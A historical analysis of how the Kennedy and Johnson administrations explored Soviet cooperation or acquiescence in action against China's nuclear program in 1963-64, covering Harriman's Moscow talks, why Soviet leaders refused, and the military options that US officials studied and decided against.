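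Kennedy sent Harriman his instruction on the same day, 15 July, in response to what Khrushchev had said at the meeting. Harriman therefore did not yet have it when he first brought up China. Khrushchev had argued that only the two superpowers could stockpile weapons. Kennedy wanted Harriman to stress that even a small force in Chinese hands "could be very dangerous to us all." Harriman was then to sound Khrushchev out on ways to slow or stop the Chinese program, and to learn whether he would be ready "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to that end.

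Kennedy did not define "action," which could have meant a diplomatic warning or a trade embargo as well as an air raid. He asked whether the Soviets would act themselves or acquiesce in American action. This was not quite joint enforcement, because the two powers would not be acting together. The request for acquiescence seems the best reason in the text itself for thinking that Kennedy had force at least partly in mind. Washington could send China a stern note without Khrushchev's permission, but it needed some assurance from him before doing anything that might bring the Soviet Union to China's defense under the 1950 treaty.

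Harriman then told Gromyko at dinner that he would like to meet Khrushchev alone. He added that it was not pressing, because Khrushchev was busy with the visiting Hungarian leader, János Kádár. Harriman reported the conversation in telegram 182, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

He sent Washington a discouraging account on 18 July, in another *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. He had pressed both Khrushchev and Gromyko on China whenever he could, "so far without anything to show for it." He had used nonproliferation to "hammer away at China," but the Soviets had brushed that off too. He now proposed to play it down, because he expected them to answer with complaints about the multilateral force and American nuclear weapons in Europe.

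Harriman had learned more from Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Zhukov told him that if "all 130 countries" joined the test ban, poorer countries, especially in Africa, would put great pressure on China to join. Since Beijing was competing with Moscow for the support of those countries, Harriman began to suspect that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China. He had some evidence for this but thought the theory still too vague to affect how he negotiated.

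Isolating China in this way was the closest thing to joint action that any Soviet is recorded as suggesting to Harriman. The treaty could embarrass Beijing, but, as Hughes pointed out to Rusk, it did nothing to slow China's weapons program.

The negotiators initialed the treaty on 25 July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Harriman saw Khrushchev again the next day. According to the department's *Editorial Note* on Kennedy's June speech, Khrushchev called the speech the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Burr and Richelson, drawing on Harriman's 27 July report, write that Khrushchev would not agree to isolate Beijing as long as France was staying out of the test ban. He played down the Sino-Soviet split and rejected Harriman's argument that a nuclear China could threaten Moscow. He said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained,"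 since those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

Hughes collected other remarks that Khrushchev made in private talks around this time, mostly without identifying the talk. Khrushchev claimed he would not be at all concerned if the Chinese exploded a device soon. He doubted they would do so within a year or two, but said he did not know how fast they were progressing. He was evasive when asked whether China might use its weapons against the Soviet Union. He also said that Chinese missiles would lighten the Soviet Union's burden, a remark Hughes attributed to bombast. Khrushchev argued that Washington could moderate China's behavior by leaving Taiwan, recognizing the government in Beijing and letting it into the United Nations before it had nuclear weapons, which would have meant reversing American policy towards China.

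Harriman clearly delivered the first part of Kennedy's message, that a nuclear China would be dangerous to everyone. The published accounts do not show him asking whether the Soviet Union would act or would accept American action, which was the rest of the message. Burr and Richelson write that he could not interest Khrushchev in discussing "political or other steps," which suggests that the conversation never reached that question. Khrushchev refused to admit that the danger existed, so the question would have been awkward to ask.

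If Harriman never asked Kennedy's question about Soviet acquiescence, Khrushchev never answered it. He declined to talk about restraining China, and he neither said he would stand aside from an American attack nor threatened to oppose one, so Washington could only guess which he would do.

### Gromyko in October 1963 and Dobrynin in September 1964

Kennedy had another opportunity when Gromyko came to see him on 10 October 1963. Gromyko conceded that a nonproliferation agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate," and he was apparently willing to see China under some indirect pressure. Kennedy asked him when China would have the bomb. Gromyko said he did not know and that the Soviet Union had given the Chinese nothing. This was false, and Khrushchev had admitted in his own private talks to giving limited help before 1960. Burr and Richelson could not establish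 whether Kennedy, who died six weeks later, took Gromyko aside to ask about joint action.

Lyndon Johnson's advisers returned to the idea in September 1964, when they expected a Chinese test soon. On 15 September they decided against an unprovoked American attack but left room for joint action if Moscow was interested. Bundy spoke to Dobrynin on 25 September, three weeks before the test. By Bundy's account, he said Washington was ready for serious private talks about what to do. Dobrynin did not reply directly but implied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said Chinese weapons did not matter against either superpower and would have only a psychological effect in Asia.

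Bundy had made nearly the same offer at lunch sixteen months earlier. Both times he invited the Soviets to talk without saying what the two governments might do to China. This vagueness made the offer easy to make and to deny, but it left Dobrynin very little to report to Moscow except that the Americans were worried.

### What Kennedy meant by "action"

Historians disagree about how far Kennedy was prepared to go. Gordon Chang, who first documented the episode publicly in a 1988 article, read the July instruction as extending to joint military action. Burr and Richelson, who had many more declassified papers, think Chang was right about Kennedy's militancy. Bundy, in his own account, also published in 1988, dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, is closer to Bundy's view and doubts that Kennedy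 had a definite plan.

Much of the support for Chang's reading comes from what people around Kennedy had already written and said. Harriman had written to Kennedy about threatening the plants, and Barber had proposed joint air strikes for the same mission. Less than four weeks before the instruction, Kennedy had heard Foster speak of bombing. When Kennedy then told Harriman to ask about "action", he must have realized that Harriman might take the word to include an attack. The government did not drop the subject after Khrushchev's rebuff. On 31 July, four days after Harriman sent his report, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a contingency plan for a conventional attack on the Chinese program.

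That request also supports Freedman's case. The Chiefs did not complete their plan until mid-December, so Harriman could hardly have been carrying a worked-out proposal for an air attack in July. American intelligence had not correctly identified the most important plants. Kennedy also appears not to have chosen a course. He was talking to Macmillan about a joint note to the Chinese, and when Chiang Kai-shek's son proposed a commando raid that September, Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down the planes.

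Bundy's account is the hardest to accept as he worded it. He had raised the matter with the Soviets twice himself, and by the end of 1963 the Joint Chiefs had produced the kind of planning he later said did not exist. He knew more about the episode than his critics did, but he had also led the effort and had more reason to play it down. His account is easier to defend if by "real intent" he meant a decision to attack, because no one has found evidence that Kennedy made one.

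On present evidence, Kennedy probably wanted to find out whether Soviet help or acquiescence would make force possible, and had not decided to use it. The Soviet answer could have changed what the United States did next. But the approach fell short of an offer of joint military action, because Kennedy did not say what each side would do.

### Foster's interview and Seaborg's diary

Foster gave the most striking evidence of Kennedy's own thinking in an interview on 5 August 1964, more than eight months after the assassination. He said Kennedy had been willing to give up the multilateral force to get Soviet cooperation against China, including physical action if necessary. According to Foster, Kennedy would "think out loud" about how easy it might be to send "an anonymous airplane," perhaps American or perhaps Soviet, to take out the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.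 The interview remained classified until 1994, and Burr and Richelson open their article with it.

Foster was recalling conversations at least eight months old, and the words he attributed to the president were his own. But the record of the June 1963 discussion confirms his memory that Kennedy raised the idea of giving up the multilateral force, and the split he described between American and Soviet action closely matches the July instruction. He also gave the interview before China's test, when he could not have known how events would turn out.

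The airplane detail is more doubtful. Its closest parallel is the "accidental drop," which came from Foster, according to Seaborg's diary. Foster may have heard Kennedy say something similar on another occasion, or a year later he may have credited Kennedy with an idea that was partly his own. Even if the quotation is accurate, it shows Kennedy thinking aloud in front of an adviser, not giving an order or asking for a plan.

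Seaborg's diary is better evidence, though for a narrower claim. It shows that Foster, the head of the arms control agency, suggested to the president, apparently in earnest, that the superpowers bomb China and call it an accident. Seaborg attended the meeting, wrote about it in an entry for the same day, and had no obvious reason to invent the remark. The entry does not show what Kennedy thought of the suggestion. Foster does not seem to have thought it through. The National Security Archive notes that an accidental bombing would have been hard to stage deep in the interior of China, where the plants were. It also found no indication on the Kennedy Library's website of whether a tape of the meeting exists.

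### Gaps in the record

The State Department left out the words about the accidental drop when it printed Seaborg's entry in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. They became public only after someone asked the Department of Energy to review the document again. The omission is a reason for caution about the rest of the series. The long telegram on the meeting of 15 July appears in facsimile, and it is hard to see how anyone could have proposed bombing China in that crowded room without leaving a trace in its twenty pages. The evidence on the private talks is weaker. The State Department's *July 1963*, a list of 27 supplementary documents, covers several of Harriman's meetings with Gromyko, but none of its short descriptions mentions China. Harriman told Washington that he had raised China with Gromyko whenever he could, so the descriptions evidently leave things out.

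The Soviet side of the conversations is almost entirely missing. Burr and Richelson cite American documents for what Khrushchev, Gromyko and Dobrynin said about the Chinese bomb, but no Soviet minutes of those talks. Soviet note-takers could be very thorough, as the minutes of Khrushchev's 1961 meeting with Chen Yi show. Their notes on Harriman's visit might settle whether he ever asked Kennedy's full question. Dobrynin's reports might show whether he thought Bundy was hinting at an attack, and whether anyone in Moscow considered agreeing.

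The American record of these approaches is also incomplete. If McCone began any planning after Bundy passed on Kennedy's concern in January 1963, it was still secret when Burr and Richelson wrote in 2000. The advisers who met on 15 September 1964 wanted Rusk to explore the matter privately with Dobrynin, but no record of such a talk has come to light. Bundy may have spoken to Dobrynin instead, or Rusk may have done so without keeping a note.

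## Why Moscow refused

Khrushchev would not discuss action against China with Harriman. He said that a Chinese bomb did not worry him and that he could not isolate Beijing while France stayed outside the test ban. Historians have added that he could not let other communists see him acting with Washington against a communist state. Some American officials thought he would not help until Washington dropped the proposed multilateral force. Without Soviet minutes of the talks, the best check on each explanation is what Soviet leaders said elsewhere and what they did.

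The most likely answer combines two of these explanations. Soviet leaders did not want China to have nuclear weapons, but they thought a usable Chinese force was years away, while helping Washington would have harmed their interests immediately. Moscow raised France mostly as a debating point. The multilateral force mattered a great deal to Moscow, but there is little evidence that dropping it would have persuaded the Soviets to help against the Chinese plants.

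### How worried Moscow was

Soviet officials made much the same argument in public and in private. In a statement of 21 August 1963, the Soviet government asked how many bombs the "imperialists" would aim at China if it strained its economy to make a few of its own. A senior Soviet official reportedly told the Indians that China might set off a nuclear device in late 1963 or 1964 but would find it almost impossible to produce warheads or missiles for many years.

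Hughes, who collected these remarks for Rusk that September, found it "almost inconceivable" that the Soviets did not genuinely oppose a Chinese nuclear force, given their quarrel with Beijing and the size of China's population, and he thought they might even dread it. Khrushchev had compared his differences with Beijing to Washington's differences with London and Paris, but Hughes suspected that Khrushchev knew how poor the comparison was. The Soviets were also arguing publicly against a Chinese bomb for the first time. They had already cut off nuclear aid to China, their ally, which suggests that they did not consider a Chinese bomb harmless.

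Hughes reconciled Moscow's words with its actions by distinguishing a first Chinese explosion from a nuclear force that could threaten the Soviet Union. He thought Moscow expected China to need at least a few more years to build such a force, and so saw no need for drastic measures yet. Soviet engineers installed equipment at Lanzhou until 1960, so Moscow had some basis for judging China's progress. But in July 1963 Khrushchev doubted that China would test within a year or two, and it tested fifteen months later. Either he misjudged the program or he was playing it down for the Americans.

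Moscow had another reason to wait. Hughes thought the Soviets hoped above all that Mao would die or lose power, and that his successors would be easier to deal with. He believed Khrushchev sincerely regarded Chinese extremism as a passing phase, and that abandoning this view would have been "tantamount to giving up his communist faith." Attacking the nuclear plants would have damaged any chance of reconciliation, probably for a generation of Chinese leaders.

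Moscow also had a less drastic way to slow China down. Without American help, it could have stopped its remaining exports to China, petroleum above all, and organized a boycott by its allies. Hughes expected the Soviets to hold back unless relations got much worse or they became more worried about China's progress. He pointed out that trade had already fallen so far that a boycott would do little damage, and that other countries might blame Moscow for it. Because a boycott might not have worked, Soviet restraint over oil is weak evidence that Moscow was unconcerned, though a government desperate to delay the bomb would probably have tried one anyway.

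### Acting against a communist state

Harriman arrived at a bad time to raise action against China. A Chinese party delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow that month for bitter ideological talks, which it broke off, possibly because of the test ban negotiations. Burr and Richelson, drawing on the historian Vladislav Zubok, write that the quarrel dismayed some Soviet leaders. They conclude that Khrushchev would have found it politically untenable to discuss action against a fellow socialist country. His joke to Harriman about expulsion from the party is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

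On 15 August, Beijing accused the Soviets of having "brazenly ganged up with the imperialist bandits" to put pressure on China by signing a treaty against nuclear tests. Moscow had signed the treaty in public and could defend it to other communist parties as a step towards peace. A joint air raid with the Americans would have given Beijing much more to criticise, and Moscow could hardly have defended it in the same way.

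Khrushchev also had reason to doubt that he could keep a deal secret. In that same statement, the Chinese disclosed that Moscow had told them privately about a nonproliferation proposal Rusk made in August 1962, and that they had sent three memoranda of protest. They also published the secret nuclear agreement of 1957. The Soviets complained that Beijing was revealing socialist countries' defense secrets. An attack would have been far harder to hide than an old agreement, since the Chinese would have had wreckage, radar tracks and perhaps captured airmen.

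The objection to this explanation is that loyalty to China evidently did not stop Khrushchev from cooperating with Washington at China's expense. Clemens argued that after 1959 the Soviets had apparently decided to accept whatever risks came with defying Beijing over their dealings with the West. Khrushchev's government signed the test ban over Chinese protests, and within weeks it was attacking China's nuclear ambitions in print.

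Khrushchev was competing with Mao to lead the communist movement. He could sign the test ban treaty with Kennedy over China's objections and still claim that leadership, but bombing China alongside the United States would have given Mao a very strong argument against him. The embarrassment of joining an American attack explains why Moscow refused joint force much better than it explains any general reluctance to hurt China.

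Hughes did not think the reluctance would last forever. If the hostility continued and China acquired a serious missile force, he expected the Soviets to send more advanced weapons to India and Indonesia. They might also try to stir up ethnic groups along the Chinese border, and might accept or privately encourage limited American military action in Southeast Asia and the Taiwan Strait. He thought they would attack China's weapons program themselves only if it was so advanced, and China so bellicose, that it threatened Soviet security. By then they would probably have renounced the alliance with China and sided openly with Washington. This was guesswork by American analysts, but it fits the Soviet approach to Washington in 1969 better than the idea that Moscow would never act against a communist state.

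### France and the isolation of China

Khrushchev's remark about France had some logic, because if he condemned China for refusing to sign the test ban, Beijing could reply that an American ally was refusing too. The Americans took the problem seriously. In *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*, Harriman described telling Gromyko privately that Kennedy was anxious to bring France in. He also asked whether it would help to add a line to the treaty expressing the expectation, or hope, that other countries would join. Kennedy wrote to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, hinting at American nuclear assistance. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, he and his advisers decided to keep the hint vague. They also wanted Harriman to urge the Soviets to say nothing if de Gaulle announced that he would not sign.

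Khrushchev was willing, however, to conclude the treaty without France. The Soviet draft named France as an original signatory, but on 15 July he told Harriman that this was not a precondition for agreement. He reserved the right to raise the question again, depending partly on whether France tested underground or in the atmosphere. The State Department notes that he agreed to drop France as an original signatory once Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later.

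Moscow's next actions are stronger evidence against the French explanation. By September, with France still outside the treaty, Hughes was reporting that Moscow was using China's failure to sign to isolate it politically. France's absence made this awkward but did not prevent it, and had even less bearing on an air attack, which did not depend on who had signed.

A theory Harriman had already formed helps explain the remark. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, sent on 18 July, he argued that Khrushchev's main concern was his battle with the Chinese, especially its effect on Soviet leadership of world communism. Harriman reasoned that Khrushchev, unable to get China to join the test ban, would try to sign up as many countries as possible so that China would stand alone on a subject that aroused strong feelings in poorer countries. He thought this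 explained the emphasis on France, since China would not be alone if France also refused to sign. Isolating China in this way would give Moscow a "trump card" in its competition with Beijing.

Harriman based much of this on his talk with Yuri Zhukov of *Pravda*. In Washington the year before, Zhukov had said that world opinion would force China to join the treaty once the two superpowers agreed. His newer proposal, which required every other country to sign, was still a way to bring China in. Harriman concluded that Khrushchev could benefit just as much if China stayed out.

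The difference mattered because Kennedy wanted to stop the Chinese program. Harriman had told Khrushchev on 15 July that, in the American view, no country could acquire a nuclear capability without atmospheric tests. If that was right, China would have given up its bomb by signing and keeping to the treaty. But Moscow could isolate China only if China refused to sign, which would leave it free to test. The treaty could therefore give Khrushchev what he wanted without stopping the Chinese program, and that is roughly what happened.

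Harriman held the theory tentatively, but Hughes reached a similar view in September with better evidence, since he could read the Soviet attacks on China that followed the signing. Hughes expected Khrushchev to sign other agreements that would embarrass Beijing, provided they also suited Moscow for other reasons. In July, when an American expressed hope that the powers could control armaments more widely before China got the bomb, Khrushchev had agreed and said he was trying to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear powers.

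### The price that nobody offered

Trading the multilateral force for Soviet help against China was an American idea. Harriman had already linked the two governments' worries about China and Germany in January 1963, as the National Security Archive notes. Moscow hated the multilateral force, which CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls "anathema" to the Soviets. When Dobrynin complained about it at his lunch with Bundy in May, he could plausibly have been suggesting that Moscow would help against China if Washington dropped the force.

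In his plan for joint air strikes, Barber assumed that the United States would have to drop or substantially change the force to get Soviet help. At a planning meeting on 13 June, the Pentagon favored pushing a nonproliferation pact "with inducements and sanctions," according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, which a White House aide wrote after the Moscow talks. Barber was keen on the idea partly because it would draw the government away from a comprehensive test ban, which the Joint Chiefs opposed. Harriman, who was less hopeful, told the meeting that if they expected the Soviets to turn down such a pact, they should either not make the trip or treat it as a propaganda exercise.

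Kennedy raised the trade with his senior advisers that June, speaking of "giving up the MLF concept" as part of a nonproliferation agreement. Bundy called the force a "bargaining point," but Rusk, citing the allies, said the United States could not take that position for the time being. Burr and Richelson report that Kennedy did not press the point, and nobody proposed the trade to the Soviets.

Rusk had more to worry about than offending West Germany. *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007), a history of the nonproliferation negotiations, divides the force's American supporters into two groups. One, led by Walt Rostow and the senior diplomat George Ball, wanted nuclear sharing to strengthen the Atlantic alliance. The other, which included Kennedy and Bundy, saw the force only as the least unattractive way to keep West Germany from getting its own bomb. If they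 gave up the force and found no other way to do this, Moscow could end up facing the German bomb it feared, and American help against China would hardly make up for that.

Giving up the multilateral force might have been easier than Rusk supposed, since Bonn eventually proved not to be committed to it, but nobody could count on that in June 1963. Rusk was also not inclined to make concessions on the force. In October he told Gromyko that the Soviet Union had "slept with China" and could hardly protest if the Americans held hands with "Miss Germany."

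It is unclear whether Khrushchev would have accepted the trade. On 15 July he volunteered several requests to the West: a nonaggression pact between NATO and the Soviet alliance, frozen military budgets, inspection posts against surprise attack, and controls on force levels in both German states. He did not connect any of them with China, and the twenty-page record does not mention the multilateral force. Three days later Harriman wrote that the Soviets would probably bring up the force if he kept pressing them about nonproliferation.

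Moscow did tie the multilateral force to a nonproliferation agreement. According to Hughes, the Soviets had told Beijing that they withheld the bomb to keep it out of West German hands, so they could not now accept a special nuclear arrangement for West Germany "without blatant discrimination against China." They were also warning the West that they would respond to the force by spreading nuclear weapons within their own bloc. Dropping the force would have removed an obstacle to a treaty. Barber assumed that it would also secure Soviet cooperation on air strikes, but no Soviet source is on record as saying so.

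The trade would also have required Khrushchev to trust Washington to keep its side after he had done his, because a later American president could revive the plan for a NATO fleet after an irreversible Soviet attack on China. In the end, the two powers settled nuclear sharing in NATO between 1964 and 1966 as part of the bargain that led to the NPT, and Moscow did not have to attack the Chinese plants.

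### Moscow's choice as an inequality

The considerations so far can go into one rough calculation. Moscow joins an American effort to stop the Chinese program if

(value of delay) − (chance of exposure × loss of standing) − (chance of war × its cost) + (side payment) > 0

The value of delay is what Moscow gains if China gets its bomb later. Exposure means that other communists learn of the Soviet part in the attack. The loss of standing includes any lost hope of mending the alliance. The side payment is whatever Washington gives in return, such as the end of the multilateral force.

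In this example with invented numbers, delay is worth 3, the chance of exposure is 0.8, the loss of standing is 5, the chance of war with China is 0.1 and the harm from such a war is 20. Without a side payment, the result is 3 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = −3, and Moscow refuses. A side payment worth 4 raises the result to +1, and Moscow joins. The table shows the result when one number changes at a time.

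| Case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No side payment | 3 − 4 − 2 | −3 |
| Side payment worth 4 | 3 − 4 − 2 + 4 | +1 |
| Chance of exposure falls to 0.2 | 3 − 1 − 2 | 0 |
| No chance of war | 3 − 4 | −1 |
| Value of delay rises to 7 | 7 − 4 − 2 | +1 |

Fair evidence suggests that Moscow saw little value in delaying China's nuclear program in 1963. Khrushchev said much the same thing to different people over four years, and Hughes, who doubted his sincerity, agreed that the Soviets saw the danger as distant. There is also good reason to think that exposure was likely and would have hurt, since the Chinese were publishing Soviet secrets and already using the test ban against Khrushchev. How much it would have hurt is much less certain, because that depends on how his colleagues and foreign communist parties would have reacted to an exposure that never happened.

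The war term is a guess, because no known Soviet remark to the Americans shows how Khrushchev rated the risk of war with China. In 1963 China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it had a large army and a long border with the Soviet Union. The guess may not matter much. With these numbers, the loss of standing alone outweighs the value of delay, so Moscow refuses even if the chance of war is zero.

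Kennedy and his advisers discussed giving up the multilateral force, so this was a possible American concession, but its value to Moscow as an inducement to attack China is unknown. The example assigns it a value of 4 only to make the sum positive. Barber in effect claimed that the true value was large enough, but he had no Soviet offer to support this.

Under Kennedy's alternative, Soviet acquiescence, Moscow could have loudly condemned an American attack while doing nothing to stop it, and China would have had less cause to fight the Soviet Union. But standing aside would have hurt Moscow too, because everyone would have seen it fail to defend its ally under the 1950 treaty. And if Khrushchev had expected the Americans to attack anyway, he would have had little reason to promise them anything beforehand, since the attack would have delayed China's nuclear program without a promise from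 him.

If Harriman was right about the test ban, the result should be compared with what Khrushchev could gain from the treaty alone, not with zero. By signing a popular treaty and letting Mao refuse it, Khrushchev could weaken China's position at little risk and with some credit to himself. A joint attack would have lost him that advantage, since sympathy would have gone to China. If the treaty alone was worth 1 to him on the same scale, a side payment of 4 would have left him with no reason to prefer the attack.

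## What a strike would have required, and the decision against it

After Khrushchev's refusal in July 1963, the United States could still have attacked China's nuclear plants alone or with help from Taiwan. American officials studied both options until September 1964. They found several ways to damage the program but none to end it, and even the optimists expected to delay it by only a few years.

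### The Joint Chiefs' list and Barber's plan

The Joint Chiefs' report of 29 April 1963 examined ways to make China accept a test ban, and attacking the plants was only one of them. According to Burr and Richelson, the Chiefs considered diplomacy, propaganda and inducements such as trade, food aid and membership in international organizations. The harsher measures included sabotage or invasion by the Nationalists, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks on the plants, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon against one chosen target. The Chiefs also listed a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border.

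General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, was more cautious in his cover memo than this list might suggest. He thought it "unrealistic to use overt military force" because China could sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. This objection is weaker against an air raid, since China would need years to rebuild a plant. LeMay also warned that Washington would struggle to justify an attack to other countries.

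He expected blockades and conventional attacks to work better with Soviet help or approval. American ships could close China's ports but not its long land border with the Soviet Union, so Moscow could have kept supplies moving during a blockade. Soviet approval of air strikes would have removed most of the danger of a war with Moscow, left Beijing without a powerful ally to appeal to, and made it harder for China to present the attack as purely American aggression. But the Chiefs assumed that Moscow had more influence in Beijing than Washington did. Burr and Richelson take this as a sign that the Chiefs had not grasped how deep the Sino-Soviet split was.

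Barber's plan for Harriman's mission put similar measures in order of severity, from political persuasion led by Moscow to joint air strikes. China might have given in to one of the early measures, before anyone bombed it. But each step would have warned China of the next, and China could have used months of persuasion to build air defenses around its plants. The plan also needed Moscow from the first step, so it failed once Khrushchev declined even to discuss the subject.

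### The commando raid

Taiwan's government was much keener than Moscow. In September 1963 McCone invited Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and the head of Taiwan's security services, to Washington. At CIA headquarters on 10 September, the younger Chiang discussed airborne raids on China's nuclear plants. He then asked Bundy for American "transportation and technical assistance" for a commando operation.

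Burr and Richelson quote Bundy's reply that the United States was "very interested in whether something could be planned" to delay China's nuclear growth, though he wanted careful study first. He was less receptive to Chiang's wider hopes of seizing territory on the mainland, and warned against anything that might start a major war or push Beijing back towards Moscow.

Kennedy sounded doubtful when he met Chiang the next day. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a place as far away as Baotou by air. Chiang answered that CIA officials had told him the day before that it was feasible. Kennedy did not want another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals," like the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba that the CIA had organized in 1961. But he did not rule out raids, and a few days later McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint group to study raids on the nuclear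 sites. Any operation would need approval from the top of both governments. The group's records are not public.

The Pentagon was also considering how to prevent or delay the Chinese bomb. On 18 November 1963, four days before Kennedy's death, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent his colleagues a paper on the subject. The agenda listed it as "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO."

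That autumn a Nationalist pilot also tried, under American direction, to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou. The planners wanted to know whether the supposed reactor was running, because they considered a running reactor off limits to attack. The flight failed. Baotou had no reactor, so a successful flight would not have detected a running one, and Washington might have concluded that the site was safe to bomb.

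Soviet acquiescence mattered less for a covert raid than for open bombing, because Moscow could more easily ignore an attack that no government admitted to. The greater danger was that China would retaliate against Taiwan. A Soviet promise to stay out would have made a wider war less likely, but it would not have protected Taiwan.

Chiang Kai-shek demanded action again after China's test. According to the State Department's *Report of Meetings* (1964), he told the CIA's Ray Cline on 24 October that American promises to defend Taiwan did not reassure him. He thought America's European allies would dissuade it from retaliating with nuclear weapons, and that any help would come too late. Washington gave him more assurances, but no raid followed.

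### The air plan

On 31 July 1963 William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would do the most damage and cause the longest delay. Burr found that in early November Taylor was dissatisfied with an "Operational Air Plan". The Chiefs completed a plan in mid-December, but its text has not come to light, so its targets and the size of the force are unknown.

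The Chiefs' plan evidently called for a great many sorties, or individual flights. This suggests that destroying the plants with conventional bombs would have been hard, though the columnist Stewart Alsop had told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that autumn that it was a "technically easy problem." Burr and Richelson think the number of sorties probably encouraged the Chiefs to suggest looking at a nuclear attack on the same plants, and they assume everyone ignored the idea. The United States could hardly have justified using nuclear weapons on China as a way to stop their spread.

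By then William Bundy was unsure that anything was "really feasible." He suggested passing the problem to the committee that oversaw CIA covert operations. On 13 December, within five months of the Pentagon's request for an air plan, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric asked McCone at the CIA to take it up. The agency was already studying commando raids.

Soviet consent would have mattered most for a large air attack. Moscow could have mistaken many American bombers flying deep into China for the start of a general war, and it would have had little time to decide. An advance agreement would have prevented that mistake, though China could still have made it. If the Soviets had joined the attack, their aircraft could also have flown some of the sorties.

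### Robert Johnson's study

By early 1964 the government had an air plan and a commando proposal but no detailed civilian analysis of whether to use either. Johnson (1964) provided one on 14 April in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*. He concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability was not important enough to justify actions that would do great political damage or carry high military risks. Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency had commented on his drafts, and Rostow told Bundy that the paper represented their broad consensus.

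The study covers four methods of attack:

| Method | Johnson's judgment |
|---|---|
| American air attack with conventional weapons | It could put the known plants out of action, but only a relatively heavy attack would force China to rebuild almost from scratch. |
| Bombing by Taiwan | Taiwan had no significant bomber force, so a raid would reveal American help. |
| Sabotage by agents inside China | The United States had too few agents there. |
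| Sabotage team dropped from Taiwan | A hundred men might overwhelm the guards and damage a plant, but would have great difficulty destroying it. |

Johnson thought covert action was politically the easiest option, if it could be done. The raiders would probably die in the attempt, though he noted that Taiwan's landing parties routinely went on missions they had almost no chance of surviving. The raiders would have to hit all the plants at once, since China would reinforce the others after the first raid. China might also keep quiet about a successful raid and make superficial repairs so that American photographs could not show whether a reactor still worked.

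No method would have delayed China's program by more than "perhaps four to five" years. Because China would keep its scientists and their knowledge, the United States would have had to destroy the laboratories and probably kill the people in them to do lasting harm. Analysts could not identify laboratories in photographs, and Johnson thought attacks on them would be even harder to justify than attacks on plants. In a summary that June, which Burr and Richelson quote, he predicted that China would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defenses. Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions.

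He also doubted that the United States knew which sites to strike. He listed two known production sites, Baotou and the "incomplete" plant at Lanzhou, and two other areas that might have plutonium facilities. The government expected to finish analyzing photographs of all of China within a year, but some of the photographs would be old, and a plutonium reactor was small enough for analysts to overlook. Johnson asked how the world would react to a "half-finished U S effort" if China went on making bombs after an attack.

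Timing was another problem. Attacking early would be better, because once China had a stockpile, the United States would also have to destroy the airfields and missiles that could deliver it. But China would not yet have given anyone an acceptable reason to attack.

Johnson looked for a reason to strike in Chinese aggression and in arms control. If China launched a major attack on Taiwan, India or South Korea, Washington could hit the nuclear plants as part of its response. But he thought attacks on that scale were the least likely Chinese action. The plants were also so far inland that nobody would mistake bombing them for a by-product of fighting near the coast.

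The arms control argument required treaties against spreading nuclear weapons and producing material for them, so that the United States could act against China for defying the treaties. Johnson thought this very unlikely to work. None of the proposed treaties provided for military sanctions. France would probably stay out, and Moscow would probably not sign without France. By the time the treaties existed, China would have tested a bomb, and other countries would regard it as an existing nuclear power, like France. He added that even an agreement on economic sanctions would count against a military attack, since the signatories would have chosen the milder penalty.

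He thought China would most likely respond to an attack with propaganda and an appeal for Soviet help. It might also strike Taiwan or, if it was fighting India at the time, an Indian reactor.

Harriman's mission left open whether Moscow would accept an American strike, and Johnson's view of the Soviets helps answer that. He thought they were very unlikely to retaliate against American forces for a conventional attack confined to the nuclear plants. But he wanted "quite clear indications" in advance that they would not intervene, and he thought they were very unlikely to give any because doing so would cause them trouble with other communists. He thought they might even head off an attack by announcing that their alliance with China still applied. So Moscow would probably have accepted a strike but refused to promise that in advance, and asking directly could have made matters worse.

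Johnson also did not think Soviet participation would make an attack legitimate. He ruled out any attack that was "simply a power play," whether by the United States alone or by both superpowers. Barber and Harriman had worried mainly about how to get Moscow's help, but Johnson thought that even with it, the two governments would need a justification other countries could accept.

### Replies to Johnson

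Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, attacked this reasoning at a planning lunch on 17 September 1964. Komer reported in a memorandum to Bundy the next day that Rowen thought his colleagues were focusing too much on the short term. Rowen argued that the Soviet Union had become vastly stronger in the fifteen years since its first nuclear test, and that China might also have crude intercontinental missiles in fifteen years. He thought a limited conventional air attack could destroy the "two key" installations and gain two to five years. He expected Moscow to approve in private, whatever it said in public.

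Johnson replied that China was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that the United States would find it very difficult to repeat the attack two or three times. Komer and Rostow worried that if Washington bombed China's plants, Egypt might follow the precedent and bomb Israel's. Some of those present thought Rowen had combined the best case for an attack with the worst case for leaving China alone, and according to Komer, Rowen "gladly conceded the point."

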